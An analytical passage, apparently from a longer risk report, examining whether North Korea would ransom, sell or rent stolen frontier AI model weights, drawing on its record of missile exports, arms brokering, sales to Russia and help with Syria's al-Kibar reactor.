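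A ransom could be large. In 2024 a company reportedly paid $75 million, the largest ransom known at the time, and frontier models cost more than that to train. But paying North Korea would be illegal. UN members must stop anyone in their jurisdiction from giving money to organisations on the UN sanctions list, which includes North Korea's Reconnaissance General Bureau. The US Treasury has also warned that it can penalise companies for paying a sanctioned group even if they did not know who was behind the demand. North Korea would therefore have to pass as an ordinary criminal gang, and its experience with Qilin and Medusa ransomware would help.

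A ransom demand would also reveal a theft that the company might never have noticed. The company could then fix the security weakness, alert the government and start looking for the stolen copy, which would make a quiet sale much harder. Extortion therefore suits someone who cannot use the model or sell it to anyone else, such as an IT worker about to be fired.

If the company refused to pay, the thief might publish the weights to frighten the next victim. North Korean IT workers have already published stolen code. If a frontier model were published, anyone who wanted to use it to cause mass casualties could get it for free and run it if they had the computers. North Korea could therefore help such people without finding a buyer, a danger that the third premise leaves out.

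### Selling copies

Governments could pay more for a stolen model than other buyers. China would gain less from one than most governments, because its own companies are close to the frontier and it has very capable hackers. A country with neither would gain more, and it could pay in oil, food or military technology, which would leave no trace on a blockchain and need no laundering.

The buyer would have no original to compare the weights with, so it would have to check that the model was genuine by testing how well it performed. A dishonest seller could set up a chat window that secretly passed the buyer's questions to the real model through an ordinary customer account, then deliver a free model under another name. To rule this out, the buyer could send engineers to test the model on a computer with no network connection. Two governments that already trade with each other could arrange this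 fairly easily.

After the sale, both the selling and the buying government would have the weights. The buyer would have good reasons to keep its copy to itself, because resale would help its rivals and might expose the purchase. But the seller could sell the weights to a second government for the same price, and the first buyer would have no way to enforce a promise of exclusivity.

Criminal gangs would be easier buyers to find, but they would have less money. Symantec found an average ransom demand of $260,000 in Medusa attacks on American healthcare and non-profit organisations since November 2025, though it did not know which of these attacks were North Korean. A gang that paid $10 million for the weights would need 39 ransoms of that size, all paid in full, to recover the price, and more to cover the cost of servers.

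Strangers trading on criminal forums often use escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer is satisfied. Escrow works badly for a file, because a dishonest buyer can keep a copy of the model, claim that it does not work and ask for the money back.

North Korea could not control what a gang did with a model after buying it. Gangs also struggle to keep their own secrets. In 2022 a disgruntled developer leaked the program that LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware gangs, used to build its malware, and other criminals were soon using it. A model sold to a gang could spread in the same way, even if the gang's leaders wanted to keep it to themselves.

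### Renting access

Qilin's developers lease out their ransomware and rely on repeat customers. North Korea could likewise lease access to a stolen model, answering customers' questions while keeping the weights on its own servers.

Renting solves the problem of proof, since a customer can try the service for a day before paying much. North Korea could even charge a share of whatever the customer stole with the model's help, as Medusa's operators do with their service, so the customer would pay only if a theft succeeded. North Korea would also keep control of the model and could cut off a customer who talked too much. A customer might train a weaker model on the answers but would not get the original.

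38 North reports that North Korean hackers have produced malicious code with tools such as WormGPT, a chatbot that its maker sold to criminals. In 2023 it reportedly cost up to about €100 a month. A thousand customers at that price would bring in €1.2 million a year. A stolen frontier model would be far better than WormGPT and could cost more. But even at $1,000 a month, the service would need more than 15,000 customers to earn $185 million a year, which is the average reported loss per North Korean attack on a cryptocurrency company in 2026, by a Chainalysis count that Greig cites. A criminal service with that many customers would not stay secret for long. Renting the model to a few successful gangs for a share of their ransoms is more plausible.

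The operator could also read everything its customers asked, learn which companies they were attacking, and rob those companies first. Experienced criminals would probably realise this and keep their best targets to themselves, which would make the service less useful to them and less profitable for North Korea.

Renting access to a stolen model would remove a large obstacle for someone planning a mass killing, because they would not need their own AI chips. The operator could refuse such a person, but only if someone read the questions and cared what the model told the customer.

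### Keeping the model for more thefts

North Korea could also make money without customers by using the model to rob more exchanges. It would not have to prove to anyone that the model was genuine, and no copy would leave the country. By the rough estimate in the previous section, this might bring in $240 million to $360 million a year, much more than a rental service could plausibly earn.

Selling copies would reduce that income, because criminals with the same model would attack the same exchanges. Their attacks would also show defenders which flaws the model could find, and the defenders would fix them. A thief who planned ahead would therefore use the model first and sell it later, when free models were nearly as good and it would not fetch much.

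This reasoning treats North Korea as a single decision-maker, which it may not be. If Moonstone Sleet stole a model and sold it, many of the lost opportunities would be TraderTraitor's. A unit that has to cover its own running costs might sell early, even though the country as a whole would earn more by waiting.

### Why the price would fall

Information is hard to sell because buyers want to know what they are getting before they pay, but once they know it they no longer need to buy it, a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. Someone selling a stolen model can partly avoid this by showing what it does without handing over the weights. But the demonstration might itself give a buyer everything they need. Someone who wanted a way into one particular bank's systems, for example, could ask the model for it during the trial and then have no reason to buy the weights.

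Resale is a bigger problem, because everyone who buys a stolen model can make copies and sell them. In an example with invented numbers, the model is worth $10 million to a new buyer in the month of the theft. That value falls by $2 million a month as free models catch up, and reaches zero after five months. Free models have recently lagged by four to seven months. Everyone who has a copy sells one more each month, and the price is the remaining value divided by the number of sellers.

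| Months since the theft | Value to a new buyer | Sellers | Price of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $10 million | 1 | $10 million |
| 1 | $8 million | 2 | $4 million |
| 2 | $6 million | 4 | $1.5 million |
| 3 | $4 million | 8 | $500,000 |
| 4 | $2 million | 16 | $125,000 |

The thief sells five copies for a total of about $16 million, more than 60% of it from the first sale. Without resale, the same five copies would have brought in $30 million.

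By the end, 31 buyers have a copy, and 26 of them bought it from someone other than the thief. The late buyers pay little more than 1% of the original price. A small group that could never have afforded to buy from North Korea might be able to pay $125,000, although it would still need a server that costs more than twice as much.

Real prices could fall faster. Copying a file costs almost nothing, so two sellers might undercut each other until the price was close to zero. Buyers who expected this would wait a month. But a first buyer might pay more than $10 million if it expected to earn money by reselling copies.

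New releases would also lower the price of the stolen weights, and a second thief might steal a newer model and offer it to the same customers.

A seller who understood this would avoid the open market and either look for one rich buyer who would keep the model secret or rent out access without handing over the file. Both options would put fewer copies into circulation than a sale to criminals.

### Compared with robbing an exchange

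By the count Greig gives, companies froze about $2.7 billion of the $6.3 billion from Binance, leaving $3.6 billion. Launderers take a share, but the MSMT does not say how much. In one of its Japanese cases, people who lent their accounts to an IT worker kept about 10% of the payments, and laundering billions in notorious stolen coins presumably costs more. North Korea would keep about $2.9 billion if the launderers took 20%, or about $2.2 billion if they took 40%.

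At $10 million a copy, North Korea would have to sell a stolen model 290 times to earn $2.9 billion. In the example with resale, the thief earns a total of about 1/180 of that amount. Even if a government paid $100 million for the weights, they would still be a less lucrative target than Binance. If TraderTraitor's hackers only wanted something to sell, attacking an AI company would be a waste of their time.

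Most thefts are much smaller, however. The MSMT lists nine for the first nine months of 2025, and the median theft brought in $12.3 million. A single sale of weights for $10 million would bring in nearly as much, though it would probably take longer and require more skill than robbing a small exchange.

The comparison also depends on the group. For Andariel or Moonstone Sleet, which get part of their money from ransoms, a $10 million sale would be a very large payment. Neither would have to give up a Binance-scale theft to go after a model.

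Nobody can freeze stolen weights, which gives them an advantage over stolen coins. The FBI can ask companies to block a wallet, but it cannot block a file on a hard drive in Pyongyang. A buyer's payment would also be safer than stolen coins, because a willing customer does not report the transaction to the police. But a stolen model may lose most of its value in six months, while a bitcoin thief can wait years for a good moment to cash out.

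North Korea might also get access to weights without setting out to steal them, much as its malware ended up running inside OpenAI. Hackers who found a way to the weights while looking for something else would only have to decide whether a possible sale was worth a few more weeks of copying, and a few million dollars might be enough. But they would be unlikely to reach the weights by accident, because companies guard them more closely than almost anything else they own. They would be more likely to come away with source code or passwords.

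The third premise is therefore most plausible for a smaller unit that needs money and gets the weights with little effort. It is much less plausible for the leadership, which has billions from Binance and could use the model for further thefts. If the leadership decided to sell, it would probably want a single government that could pay well and keep the sale secret. A government that already buys North Korean weapons would be the easiest to approach.

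## Missile sales and who bought them

North Korea has delivered complete ballistic missiles to at least eight governments since the 1980s. Armed groups including Hezbollah and Hamas have also obtained North Korean rockets or grenade launchers, mostly through other countries. These sales are the best evidence on the fourth premise, that a stolen model would reach people who want to kill on a large scale, directly or through an earlier buyer.

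### Copied Scuds

North Korea's missile industry began with Scuds, which can hit a target about 300 kilometres away. The Soviet Union had supplied them to Egypt, which passed some on to North Korea. Egypt also helped North Korea copy them, according to *Missile Issue Brief*.

Iran was an early customer. It was at war with Iraq for most of the 1980s, and Iraq began firing Scuds at Iranian cities in 1982, as Pollack recounts in *Ballistic Trajectory*, a 2011 study of the missile market. Iran replied from 1985 with Soviet Scuds obtained through Libya and Syria, and turned to North Korea when it needed more. Each side carried out hundreds of missile strikes in the last eight months of the war, so North Korea was supplying a government that used such missiles against cities.

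Pollack estimates that developing countries received about 1,200 ballistic missiles between 1987 and 2009, more than 40% of them (roughly 500) from North Korea. More than 80% of those 500 arrived by the end of 1993. North Korea therefore delivered nearly 60 missiles a year through 1993 and about six a year afterwards.

These numbers are approximate. Pollack took them from annual reports to the US Congress, which round most deliveries to the nearest ten and group them into four-year periods. The reports also include North Korea in an "all others" category, and Pollack counts every missile in that category as North Korean because no other country in it seems to have exported any.

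The table combines Pollack's account with Salisbury and Dolzikova's *Profiting From Proliferation* (2023) and the Wisconsin Project's *North Korea Missile Milestones*. The Nodong is a larger, longer-range version of the Scud.

| Buyer | What it got | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Scuds in the 1980s, Nodongs in the 1990s, later a missile with a still longer range | Built its own missiles and offered at least one type for export |
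| Syria | About 24 improved Scuds and 20 launchers in 1991–92, then parts, factories and advisers | Remained a customer until at least 2019 |
| Pakistan | Nodongs and the means to make them in the mid-1990s | One of its laboratories was marketing missiles based on them by 1999 |
| Egypt | Scuds and parts | Authorities seized Scud parts on their way there in 2013 |
| Libya | Scuds | Gave up its longer-range missiles after 2003 |
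| United Arab Emirates | Scuds, with a second round of deliveries from about 1999 | Kept a small arsenal |
| Yemen | Scuds, including 15 in December 2002 | Lost control of its arsenal to the Houthis |
| Iraq | Nothing, despite negotiations from 1999 to 2002 | Reportedly lost a $10 million advance payment |

Salisbury and Dolzikova add Myanmar and Vietnam, which received Scud technology, though the details of the Myanmar deals are obscure. The Iraqi case is a warning to anyone thinking of buying a stolen model from North Korea, because a buyer under sanctions who pays in advance cannot go to court if nothing arrives.

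### Parts, factories and advisers

North Korea also sold the means to make missiles. It helped Syria build two missile factories, near Aleppo and Hama, and its traders bought equipment for them around the world, according to Berger's *Target Markets* (2017). Its technicians reportedly helped Syria develop a warhead that can change course on its way down. A group of Syrian engineers is said to have stayed in North Korea from 2011 to 2017.

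An unnamed government told the UN panel of experts that by 2019 North Korea no longer shipped whole missiles, and instead sent technicians and set up a supply chain in the buyer's country. The government had seen this in Egypt, Iran and Syria.

North Korea sold missile factories even though a customer with its own factory has little reason to buy more finished missiles and may become a competitor, as Iran and Pakistan did. It would face a similar choice with stolen model weights, because a buyer who has the file can use it indefinitely and sell copies. The missile trade suggests that the risk of losing later sales would not stop North Korea from selling the weights.

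Salisbury and Dolzikova, who interviewed 20 experts, think North Korea would hesitate to export its newest long-range missiles because an enemy who captured one could learn how North Korea's nuclear deterrent works. Some of the experts disagreed and thought any missile might be for sale at the right price. That worry would not apply to a stolen American model, because the secrets in it are not North Korea's.

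### What the sales earned

North Korea has admitted that it sells missiles for money. In 1998 its official news agency wrote that the exports were "aimed at obtaining foreign money we need at present". Wertz and Lewis (2013), in *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program*, add that the sales helped pay for further missile development.

The revenue from these sales is much less clear. Salisbury and Dolzikova found estimates in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but from sources that were old, vague or hard to check. The most detailed price list comes from *The Mole*, a 2020 documentary in which an actor posing as an arms investor visited Pyongyang in 2017. It listed an improved Scud with an explosive warhead at $2.795 million and a Nodong at $4.94 million, with no discount for buying five. Salisbury and Dolzikova could not verify the list but consider the prices plausible.

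At the Scud price, 500 missiles would have brought in about $1.4 billion over 23 years, less than a quarter of what North Korean hackers took from Binance in one evening. The true total could be considerably higher, because this estimate leaves out launchers, factories, training and changes in price. Even so, North Korea can probably earn far more from hacking than it ever did from selling missiles.

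The salesmen have strong reasons to keep selling. Many work from embassies that must fund themselves and send money home. One official in Syria, a major general, made more than €100,000 by supplying ball bearings and fibre-optic cable and bringing in three technicians. The Small Arms Survey's *Covert Carriers* describes diplomats who used false passports to get around travel bans. According to Salisbury and Dolzikova, leaders in Pyongyang almost certainly decide on missile and nuclear deals, but people abroad are under pressure to find customers and propose sales. If a stolen model were for sale, offers might reach the leadership in the same way.

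### Why the missile sales fell

Sales of complete missiles collapsed after 1993, too early for some of the usual explanations. The Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led effort to stop suspicious cargoes, began in 2003, and the UN arms embargo began in 2006. In 2005 Denmark's ambassador to Washington said missile shipments had fallen significantly since the initiative began, and the US State Department agreed. But Pollack found no meaningful change in deliveries after 2003.

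Better smuggling is not a convincing explanation either. Seizures of North Korean missile goods fell after 2000, while seizures of its other weapons rose sharply. If North Korea had become better at hiding its cargoes, both should have fallen.

The editors who introduced *Policy Forum 11-24*, a shorter article by Pollack (2011), attributed the decline in North Korea's missile sales to Western sanctions and a growing number of suppliers. Pollack's longer study gives little support to the second explanation. After 1993 North Korea delivered almost two-thirds of the complete missiles sold worldwide, and until 2009 no other country seems to have delivered any to the Middle East.

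The competition came from other kinds of weapon. In 1991 an American-led coalition defeated Iraq with aircraft and cruise missiles, and Iraq's Scuds did not prevent it. Several Arab governments then bought Western aircraft and missile defences. Missiles can take up to two years to arrive after a contract, so a loss of interest in 1991 fits a fall in deliveries after 1993.

Pollack also found that Iran and Pakistan had learned to build their own missiles, while countries such as the United Arab Emirates already had as many as they wanted. American pressure discouraged others. In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped the *So San*, a North Korean ship carrying 15 Scuds to Yemen. The United States let the delivery go ahead after Yemen promised it would be the last.

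Sanctions better explain why the business failed to recover. Berger divides North Korea's customers since 2006 into three types. "Resilient" customers, such as Syria and Iran, know about the sanctions but buy anyway, and probably account for most of the income. "Reluctant" customers, such as Ethiopia, would rather buy elsewhere but depend on North Korea for cheap weapons or for repairs to old ones. "Ad hoc" customers, such as the Republic of the Congo, have no special tie to North Korea and may know little about the sanctions. Berger thinks one of the sanctions' greatest successes has been keeping modern weapons technology out of North Korea, which leaves it with ageing goods to sell.

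A stolen frontier model would avoid two of the difficulties of selling missiles. It would be modern, at least for a few months, and there would be no cargo for customs officers to find. Buyers would still face the political risk. Governments with good relations with the United States would probably refuse, leaving those with less to lose.

### Hezbollah and Hamas

North Korea has helped armed groups since the 1960s. Young (2017) calls the policy "guerilla internationalism", under which Kim Il-sung trained and supported revolutionaries in Africa and Asia. According to Brookings' *Expect to see more North Korean weapons reach nonstate armed actors*, North Korea later supported Islamist groups too, including Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Palestinian group Hamas. Both also have close ties to Iran, so it is hard to tell whether North Korea sold them a weapon or Iran gave it to them.

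The best evidence of direct help to Hezbollah concerns tunnels. In July 2014 an American court found that North Korea had helped the group build bunkers and tunnels in southern Lebanon before its 2006 war with Israel. The court held North Korea and Iran liable for supporting the rocket attacks of that war. North Korea did not defend itself, so no one challenged the evidence in court.

The evidence on rockets suggests that Iran was the supplier. In 2009 Israel stopped the *Francop*, a ship carrying 500 tons of weapons from Iran to Syria, and published 250 photographs of the cargo. 38 North's *North Korea, Hamas, and Hezbollah* (2014) uses them to trace the history of 122-millimetre rockets found on board. The crates had false labels and what looked like North Korean factory stamps, and the serial numbers suggested that the rockets dated from 1988. The cargo also included Spanish and Soviet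 munitions of about the same age. The most likely explanation is that Iran had bought all these munitions for its war with Iraq and was passing the leftovers to Hezbollah two decades later.

In December 2009 Thai authorities found 35 tons of North Korean weapons on an Il-76 transport plane that had landed in Bangkok with papers listing oil-drilling equipment, according to Lewis in *Oryx Blog on DPRK Arms Exports*. The weapons included rockets, grenade launchers and portable anti-aircraft missiles, and were worth more than $16 million in total. Israel said they were for Hamas and Hezbollah, while the White House mentioned only Hamas.

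The Bangkok cargo is strong evidence that North Korea was still exporting weapons illegally, but weaker evidence about who bought them. 38 North counts it among four North Korean cargoes bound for Iran or Syria that authorities seized in 2008 and 2009. It found that Iran had at least handled the transport of every seized cargo allegedly linked to Hezbollah or Palestinian groups. Even if the weapons were for Hamas, North Korea may have dealt only with Iranians.

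Claims that North Korea had armed Hamas resurfaced after the group attacked Israel in October 2023. According to the Stimson Center's *North Korea’s Covert Alliance with Iran-Aligned Militias in the Middle East*, Israel reportedly captured a North Korean F-7 rocket-propelled grenade from Hamas, and a South Korean official said North Korean artillery shells had been found near the Gaza border. Pyongyang denied arming Hamas. Bechtol (2025) goes further, describing North Korea and Iran as often working together to supply the group with weapons and training.

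A captured grenade is good evidence of who made it but poor evidence of who sold it, or when. The *Francop* rockets, for example, were about 21 years old. It is fairly certain that Hamas has had North Korean weapons, but much less certain that it bought them from North Korea.

### The Houthis and the Tamil Tigers

The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, got North Korean missiles without buying them. When Yemen received its last Scuds in 2002, its president promised the United States that they would not go to any third party. In 2014 the Houthis captured the capital. With the help of army units that had changed sides, they took over much of the country's arsenal, and the government could no longer keep that promise. The Houthis fired Scuds at Saudi Arabia in 2015.

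UN investigators reported that a Syrian arms trafficker later tried to broker a more direct deal, offering North Korean weapons to the Houthis. They also reported that a Houthi official had invited North Koreans to Damascus in 2016 to discuss transferring technology. This is good evidence that the parties were interested in a deal, but not that North Korea delivered anything.

The Tamil Tigers, who fought for a separate state in Sri Lanka until their defeat in 2009, may be the closest case to a direct sale. They had no friendly government like Iran to buy for them, but they had money, ships and purchasing agents. Young writes that North Korea under Kim Jong-il armed them, and Berger lists them among the groups that appear to have kept buying after 2006. The public evidence is thin, and it is unclear whether the sellers in Pyongyang dealt with the Tigers or only with middlemen.

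If the account is right, the Tigers show that a group could get North Korean weapons without a state sponsor. They also pioneered the large-scale use of suicide bombers, so North Korea was evidently willing to sell to a group known for killing civilians. But the Tigers wanted rifles and rockets for a war over territory, which is very different from trying to start a pandemic.

### Private brokers

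In October 2026 an American court sentenced the arms dealer Sasa Micev to 60 months in prison. The US Department of Justice's *Bosnian National Sentenced for Violating International Sanctions Against North Korea* (2026) describes how he and a partner in New Mexico tried to buy Igla missiles, which one person can carry and fire at an aircraft. In 2020 they discussed prices and tried to get the missiles with falsified documents. Late that year they travelled to Ankara to complete the deal, but it collapsed after they and the North Korean sellers disagreed over the price.

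The case matters because a single Igla could bring down an airliner with hundreds of people on board. The North Koreans were apparently willing to sell such missiles through private dealers, and the known reason the deal failed was money. It is unclear who would have received the missiles or how much the North Koreans knew about the recipient. The false documents may have named a respectable buyer, whether or not the North Koreans believed it.

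Micev was not the first private dealer to approach the North Koreans. Salisbury and Dolzikova mention a British dealer, Michael Ranger, who was offered North Korean weapons at apparently low prices about ten years before their study. *The Mole*, if accurate, is an even clearer case, because the supposed investor had no government behind him and still received a price list for ballistic missiles.

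A broker selling a stolen model would be harder to catch than Micev, who had to arrange documents, transport and a meeting in Turkey. Each of these steps gave investigators a chance to notice, whereas selling a file would require only a buyer, a payment and a hard drive.

### Shells and missiles for Russia

Russia is now the largest customer, although it helped impose the sanctions as a permanent member of the UN Security Council. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) dates the start of the main deliveries to September 2023. By spring 2025 North Korea had sent more than 20,000 containers of munitions and related goods for the war in Ukraine.

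Estimates of the number of shells and rockets vary widely. One government told the MSMT that Russian ships had carried as many as 9 million rounds in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a research group, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million rounds between August 2023 and March 2025. The figures may differ partly because the government's estimate covers more types of ammunition.

North Korea sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024. By Pollack's figures, that is more than it delivered to the whole developing world in the 16 years after 1993. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that examines captured weapons, found a missile in Ukraine with a part that North Korea had probably made in 2024, so the missiles were not all old stock. North Korea also supplied heavy guns, rocket launchers and anti-tank missiles, and sent more than 11,000 soldiers.

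Russia keeps the price secret, but at an invented price of $500 a round, the Open Source Centre's count would be worth $2.1 billion to $2.9 billion over 20 months, and the figure of 9 million rounds would be worth $4.5 billion in one year. But the MSMT's estimate that a third of North Korea's foreign currency comes from theft implies a total of only about $3.6 billion in 2024. So Russia must have received fewer rounds, paid less for them, or paid partly in goods.

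Barter is well documented. According to the MSMT, Russia has supplied North Korea with far more refined oil than the UN limit allows. It has also provided at least one Pantsir air-defense vehicle and signal-jamming equipment. Russian data on how North Korea's missiles performed in Ukraine has helped North Korea improve the missiles' guidance. A government that wanted a stolen model could also barter for it, and military technology may be worth more to Kim Jong Un than cash.

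The Russian trade also involves private dealers. In October 2026, Ukraine's security service accused an "arms baron" linked to the North Korean shipments of being responsible for thefts of military equipment in Kyiv, according to *Ukraine blames smuggling scheme on man tied to North Korea-Russia arms sales* (Sokolin, 2026). Ukraine is at war with Russia, so it is not a neutral source. If the accusation is correct, a dealer who worked for a government was also doing illegal business elsewhere, and such a person could easily sell an extra copy of a model.

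### KOMID and stablecoins

North Korea's main arms dealer is the Korea Mining Development Trading Corporation (KOMID), which has been under UN sanctions since 2009. It has long sold missiles and missile parts, including in Syria and Iran. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) found that KOMID used cryptocurrency for both payments and sales between January 2024 and September 2025. North Korean officials also made deals in stablecoins for military equipment and copper during that period.

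Stablecoins solve an old problem for arms dealers, whose money a bank may refuse to handle. The issuer can still freeze the coins, as happened after the Binance theft, but only once it learns which wallet belongs to KOMID. A payment from a willing buyer would attract much less attention than $6 billion in stolen coins.

If North Korea wanted to sell a model, KOMID would already have foreign customers and a way to be paid. But its contacts are mostly defence ministries and arms dealers, and few of them would know how to test a language model. The hackers or IT workers would probably have to do the technical part of the sale.

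### Whether North Korea still needs risky customers

In 2023 some experts Salisbury and Dolzikova interviewed wondered whether North Korea would give up missile sales for easier ways to earn money, such as stealing cryptocurrency. Salisbury and Dolzikova replied that the country might be so poor that it had to take money wherever it could. That answer is less convincing now, because Russia has bought millions of shells and about $3.5 billion from Binance was never frozen.

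With this much income, the leadership can turn down a small buyer who might cause serious trouble. It also has more to lose if an attack is traced to a North Korean sale, because that could embarrass Moscow. And Russia uses up weapons that North Korea might otherwise have offered to someone else.

Yet the salesmen seem to have carried on. KOMID was doing deals in stablecoins while the Russian trade was at its height and after the $1.5 billion Bybit theft. The Igla talks also took place when North Korea was already stealing cryptocurrency on a large scale, although its borders were closed because of COVID-19 and it had little trade. The embassies and trading companies still have to support themselves, and money that hackers bring to Pyongyang does not necessarily reach them.

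Russia's purchases could also bring in new customers. Salisbury and Dolzikova warned that other governments might feel free to buy North Korean weapons once a permanent member of the Security Council was doing so. If Russian demand falls, North Korea will have busy arms factories and no comparable buyer, and may look harder for others.

On balance, the new income makes a risky sale less likely if Kim Jong Un has to approve it, but has little effect on sales that a trading company makes on its own. A frontier model would probably be important enough to need his approval.

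### Who got the weapons

The Bush administration once accused North Korea of being "open for business with anyone", according to Pinkston's *Domestic Politics and Stakeholders in the North Korean Missile Development Program* (2003). North Korea's known missile customers include Iran and Syria, but also Egypt, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, which were friendly with the United States. Salisbury and Dolzikova found no sign that it has chosen its customers by ideology since the Cold War.

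North Korea's known buyers of ballistic missiles have all been governments. The armed groups it supplied got smaller weapons, and Iran backed those with the best-documented supplies. They also had territory to defend and political aims. There is no well-documented North Korean sale to al-Qaeda, Islamic State or a religious cult that wanted mass death.

The absence of known sales to these groups is only limited reassurance. North Korea may have refused them, or they may never have asked. Much of the public record also comes from intercepted shipments, so a successful secret sale could be missing from it.

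Resale is better documented. Of the seven governments that got complete missiles from North Korea before Russia did, at least three became a source of North Korean weapons or technology for others. Two acted by choice. Iran apparently passed old rockets to Hezbollah, and a Pakistani laboratory marketed missiles based on North Korean designs, though it may not have found a buyer. The third, Yemen, lost its Scuds to the Houthis.

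These transfers were often slow. The *Francop* rockets spent about two decades in storage, and the Houthis took over Yemen's arsenal about twelve years after its last delivery. A stolen model would be out of date long before then. But the owner of a model can pass on a copy and keep using the original, whereas Iran had to give up its rockets to supply Hezbollah. An employee could also pass on a copy without the owner noticing.

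The record therefore gives little support to the idea that North Korea would knowingly sell a model to someone who would use it to cause mass casualties. Such a person would more plausibly get one from a reseller, particularly if the first buyer were a broker or a government that arms militant groups.

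## The reactor in Syria and other nuclear and chemical transfers

The most dangerous export that investigators have traced to North Korea is a nuclear reactor that it helped Syria build in secret at al-Kibar, in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor. Israel bombed the reactor in September 2007, before it could start up. The case matters for the fourth premise because the Syrian government later used poison gas on its own citizens. It also matters for the fifth because the sale became public and other governments had to decide how to respond to North Korea.

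The reactor was a type that runs on natural uranium, using graphite to slow the neutrons and gas to carry away the heat. Some of the uranium turns into plutonium, which a separate plant can extract from the used fuel (reprocessing). A country can make bomb material this way without learning to enrich uranium. Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, called the design "very efficient" at producing material for weapons (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). If the reactor gave off about 25 megawatts of heat, roughly as much as North Korea's own reactor at Yongbyon, and ran for 300 days a year, it would have made between six and seven kilograms of plutonium annually, about enough for one bomb.

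### Ten years of secret work

The Washington Times (2018) traces the military alliance between North Korea and Syria to the 1960s, when North Korean pilots flew missions for the Syrian air force. North Korean soldiers helped Syria against Israel in 1973, and the missile sales followed. American intelligence officials later said that nuclear cooperation probably began as early as 1997. They also said that people from Yongbyon visited Syria several times before construction started in 2001.

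*Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026), an investigation by the Saudi-owned magazine Al Majalla, describes how President Bashar al-Assad hid the project even from his own generals. He gave it to an aide, Brigadier General Mohammed Suleiman, who ran it outside the defence ministry. Suleiman distrusted electronic communications and sent plans on paper, in wax-sealed envelopes, by motorcycle courier. Technicians went to the site for particular jobs and knew nothing about the rest of the project.

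The secrecy worked for years. Amos Yadlin, who then headed Israel's military intelligence, estimated that in 2006 Israel knew "5 or 6 out of 100" about Syria's nuclear work and its links with North Korea. The United States had suspected nuclear cooperation for some time but did not know what the building in the desert was.

Israel found out about the reactor in early March 2007, according to the journalist David Makovsky, when its agents entered the Vienna home of Ibrahim Othman, head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, while he was at an IAEA meeting. In less than an hour they copied the contents of his computer, including photographs from inside the reactor building. In another Israeli account, agents bugged a Syrian official's laptop in a London hotel that July. Both may have happened, but the July operation cannot have been how Israel found out, because its prime minister, Ehud Olmert,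 had seen the Vienna material by 8 March.

Olmert asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush preferred to expose it and apply diplomatic pressure. Israeli intelligence thought the reactor was about two months from starting up, so Israel acted alone and destroyed the building on the night of 5–6 September.

Syria said nothing nuclear had been there. In October it demolished what was left, cleared the site and put up a new building. Zappei and Colborne (2026) report in *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* that Grossi thinks the Syrians may also have set off explosions to hinder an investigation.

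For seven months the public had little evidence. In *Syrian "Copy" of Yongbyon?* (2007), the arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis was sceptical of press reports that Israel had hit a copy of the Yongbyon reactor. He pointed out that American analysts had needed years to work out what kind of reactor North Korea was building in the 1980s, and that the New York Times had already published a correction for overstating the case. He accepted that the Israelis might believe the claim, but he did not think the evidence then available supported it.

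### The case against North Korea

On 24 April 2008 American officials answered some of these doubts at a briefing in Washington. They showed photographs taken inside the building and said North Korea had helped build a reactor there. By later accounts, Michael Hayden, the head of the CIA, had been more cautious in private the year before. He had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that North Korea and Syria had worked together on nuclear technology for a decade, but only medium confidence that North Korea had built this reactor. He had low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme, because the CIA had found no reprocessing plant and no work on a bomb.

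The photographs are the best evidence of what the building was. They show a steel-lined concrete vessel under construction and the openings in its top for fuel and control rods. Satellite images could show only a plain square block, because the Syrians had added outer walls and a roof that hid the building's shape.

The reactor's design points to North Korea more than to any other country. Its openings were arranged much like those at Yongbyon, and American officials said that only North Korea had built a reactor of this kind in the previous 35 years. But the Yongbyon reactor follows British plans from the 1950s that were openly available. Syria could in theory have used the same plans, so the similarity makes North Korean help probable but doesn't prove it.

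One photograph in the briefing showed Othman in Syria with Chon Chibu, who ran the plant at Yongbyon that makes reactor fuel. It shows that senior people in the two nuclear programmes knew each other. Their meeting could have had an innocent purpose, but Syria had no declared reactor that could use the fuel Chon's plant made. Yadlin has since said that Israel also had pictures of several North Koreans inside the building. Those pictures would be much stronger evidence, but they do not seem to be public.

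The purchases would be the strongest evidence if outsiders could check them. The officials said that in 2002 North Koreans were buying equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria, and that in 2006 a cargo went from North Korea, probably to al-Kibar, but they published no invoices or shipping papers. The IAEA separately asked Syria why it had bought graphite, pumps and barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding, and Syria gave civilian explanations. Syria's purchases strengthened the case that it was building a reactor but did not show who had helped.

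In August 2026, a Syrian former director at the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, the body responsible for Syria's missiles and chemical weapons, said that the crucial know-how for the reactor, including the design, had come from North Korea. He said Syria provided the land, the guards and the basic facilities. He spoke anonymously and 19 years after the strike, but his knowledge did not come from Israel or the United States.

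That independence is useful because nearly all the other evidence passed through Israeli or American intelligence. The American agencies had been badly wrong about Iraq's weapons five years earlier. In this case, inspectors have since confirmed the agencies' account of the building.

### What the inspectors found

Syria let the IAEA visit the bombed site in June 2008 and then blocked further visits. The inspectors' samples contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli bombs, but the IAEA replied that their chemical composition did not fit that explanation. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The next month the agency's board found Syria in breach of its obligations and reported the matter to the UN Security Council, which took no action.

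Inspectors began making progress again in 2024, shortly before Assad fell, when they took samples at three other places connected with the reactor. One had a significant number of man-made uranium particles, according to the Arms Control Association (2025), an American non-profit group. Some were consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, an early step in making fuel. Syria's new president, Ahmed al-Sharaa, gave the IAEA unrestricted access in June 2025.

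On 17 July 2026 Syria told the agency about a site it had never declared. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) places it outside Damascus, hundreds of kilometres from the reactor. Grossi's team had to "tear down walls" and squeeze through narrow passages to reach what was inside.

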